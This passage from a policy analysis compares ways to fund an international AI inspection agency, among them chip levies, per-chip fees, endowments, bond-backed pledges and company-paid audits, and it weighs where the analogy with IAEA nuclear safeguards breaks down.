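Governments could charge companies a levy instead. At 2025 prices, a 1% levy on the sale of an H100 chip would bring in about $310, so raising $400 million a year would require sales of about 1.3 million chips.

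A levy on chip sales would give the agency a reason to approve transfers it should refuse. In Scher and colleagues' draft, chip transfers need the agency's approval, and factories must stop making AI chips where the agency can't track them. Under a levy, the agency would lose money every time it refused. Its income would also fall in a year of weak sales, even though it would still have to monitor the chips sold earlier.

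A yearly fee on chips already in monitored data centres would avoid both problems. The fee would be the agency's budget divided by the number of chips. With a budget of €400 million and ten million H100s' worth of chips, it would be €40 per H100 equivalent, a little over 0.1% of the purchase price. If the number of chips halved, the fee would double to €80 and the agency's income would stay the same.

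A levy on training runs would not work under this treaty, because the treaty would ban the most expensive runs. By Scher and colleagues' figures, the largest run it allows would use 16 H100s for two years. If the chips last four years, that uses up about $250,000 of their value. A 10% levy on that run would raise $25,000, and the agency would need 16,000 such runs a year.

The Secretary-General's 2025 report describes a voluntary version of a levy, in which a group of technology companies would donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions to the fund for poorer countries. Raising $400 million this way would require transactions worth between $800 billion and $4 trillion. The report cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year, for Unitaid, a global health agency. An inspection agency could hardly rely on donations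 that a company could end after an unfavorable inspection.

A compulsory levy would need national laws, since an international agency can't tax companies itself. The United States could block the plan by not passing such a law, or pass it and keep the money. Collecting the levy at chip factories would also be difficult, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and is not a UN member. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, which could serve as a model.

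Once the laws were in place, though, a levy would help an AI agency avoid two of the IAEA's worst problems. The agency wouldn't have to compete with embassies and aid programmes for money or wait for Congress to approve a contribution each year. A court can also make a company pay, whereas the IAEA can only take away the vote of a member that doesn't pay.

If AI companies paid for the agency, it would depend on an industry that wants lenient rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) names capture by industry as a risk for any international AI body. It would be safer to send the companies' money straight to the agency under a fixed formula and give them no seats on its board, though they could still lobby their governments to lower the rate.

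### An endowment or long-term pledges

An endowment would pay for the agency out of investment returns. It would have to equal the yearly budget divided by the share of the fund that the agency can safely spend each year. If that share is 4% after inflation, a €400 million budget requires an endowment of €10 billion, nearly 23 times the IAEA's regular budget. At 3%, it requires €13.3 billion.

Funding an agency in advance would give it the strongest protection against late dues and political pressure, because contributors couldn't withhold money they had already paid. But they might refuse to give up so much leverage at the start. Some would also worry that an agency with a guaranteed income would have little reason to listen to complaints about waste.

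An endowment is also a poor way to fund an agency whose costs keep growing. If costs rose by 10% a year above inflation, a €10 billion fund earning 4% would run out after about 16 years.

A multi-year replenishment requires less money at once. Contributors would pledge, say, €1.2 billion to cover three years. If new pledges arrived well before the old ones ran out, the agency could offer staff longer contracts than the two or three years typical of donor-funded posts in the IAEA's nuclear security division. But if a government skipped one pledging round, its contribution would be missing for all three years. For a country expected to give 22%, the shortfall would be €264 million.

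Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines, can spend governments' pledges before they are paid. According to the Secretary-General's report, governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank helps turn them into bonds. Investors buy the bonds, Gavi gets the money, and the governments' later payments repay the investors. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

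If governments together pledged €100 million a year for 20 years to an AI agency, it could borrow about €1.36 billion upfront against those pledges at 4% interest. Governments would pay €2 billion in total. Borrowing this way could suit laboratories, secure computing and research on inspection methods. It would be a poor way to pay salaries, because the agency would have spent the money long before governments finished paying it back.

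Binding pledges would not fully solve the problem of unpaid dues, since IAEA contributions are legally binding too. A government might be more careful about defaulting on a bond, because that would anger investors as well as diplomats. But Congress normally approves American contributions a year at a time, so bond buyers would have to judge whether future Congresses would honour a 20-year promise.

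### Payment by the inspected company

Governments could also leave much of the checking to independent auditors and charge the audited companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that AI companies should pay for verification because they profit from products that create risks. A company should not be able to choose its evaluator or influence the result.

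This separation addresses a problem familiar from financial auditing. An auditor that a company hires directly can lose the next contract by reporting something unwelcome. If companies instead pay into a common pool and an independent body assigns the auditors, an auditor doesn't lose work by writing a harsh report.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends a law that requires payment in advance, allows enforcement against companies that don't pay, and provides for a sufficient reserve. The law would also ban companies from buying a favourable evaluation or suppressing concerns an evaluator finds.

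Fees would follow a sliding scale, like that of the International Accord, a factory-safety agreement in the garment industry. Suppose the pool needs €60 million and three companies have revenues of €20 billion, €5 billion and €1 billion. They would pay €46.2 million, €11.5 million and €2.3 million in proportion to their revenue. The largest company would provide 77%, a higher share than any country pays at the IAEA. Such a large share would be tolerable only if the company couldn't refuse to pay.

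Charging each company for its own inspections would be harder on small developers than on large ones. The smallest training run that needs approval under Scher and colleagues' draft takes 16 H100s about a week, which costs about $2,500 in chip depreciation. A visit by two inspectors could easily cost more than the run. Large companies would hardly notice the same fee, so it might protect them from competition.

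If an auditor could order extra investigations at the company's expense, the company would suspect it of inventing work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* suggests copying the British financial regulator, which can require a review by outside experts. For AI, a panel of skilled evaluators would do the extra investigations, and someone independent would have to approve the scope and budget of each one.

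This could work well within one country. It is less convincing between rivals, because China would not trust a report on an American company from an auditor appointed under American law and paid by American companies. An international agency could collect the fees and assign its own inspectors, but both governments would still have to let them in.

### Where the comparison with nuclear inspection fails

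The UN advisers pointed out that nuclear energy depends on well-defined processes and particular materials, and that governments control much of this. Private companies make most of the most powerful AI systems. Inspectors would have to examine these companies' code and training data, which would be valuable to competitors. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices away from a site, but protecting this information would raise security and staff costs.

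Salaries would probably be higher too, because AI companies can pay people with the right skills far more than UN pay scales allow. If each inspector cost €400,000 a year instead of €200,000, permanent teams at 200 sites would cost €800 million a year.

The advisers also thought that dangerous uses of AI would be cheaper and easier to hide than nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues disagree about the largest systems. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to conceal because of its size and electricity use, and they think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. Finding the chips might become quite difficult below about 100. An agency that watched only the largest data centres could therefore have costs similar to the IAEA's, while one that had to find every group of 17 chips would need much more help from police and intelligence services.

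There is no settled way to inspect AI either, whereas the IAEA has decades of practice with seals, cameras and measuring nuclear material. Scher and colleagues would like chips that can report securely on how their owners use them, and cite an estimate that good ones would take two to five years to develop. Until then, governments would be paying both for inspectors and for research on the chips meant to replace them. China and the United States would be unlikely to trust each other's devices inside their data centres, so the agency might have to pay for two versions of each device, or for joint development that took longer.

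Costs could also change much faster than they have at the IAEA, where the number of facilities under safeguards took about 25 years to triple. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability to a third each year. The agency would have to lower its limit just as quickly to keep the same control over what people could build. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. This is one reason Scher and colleagues also want to ban research into such methods.

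An agency in this position could not do its work on a budget that rose only with inflation. Members could agree in advance on a formula tied to workload, such as €100 million for headquarters plus €1.5 million for each site. The budget would then be €400 million with 200 sites and €700 million with 400. But governments that refused the IAEA a 3.8% adjustment for rising prices would probably not let another agency's budget rise by 75% automatically.
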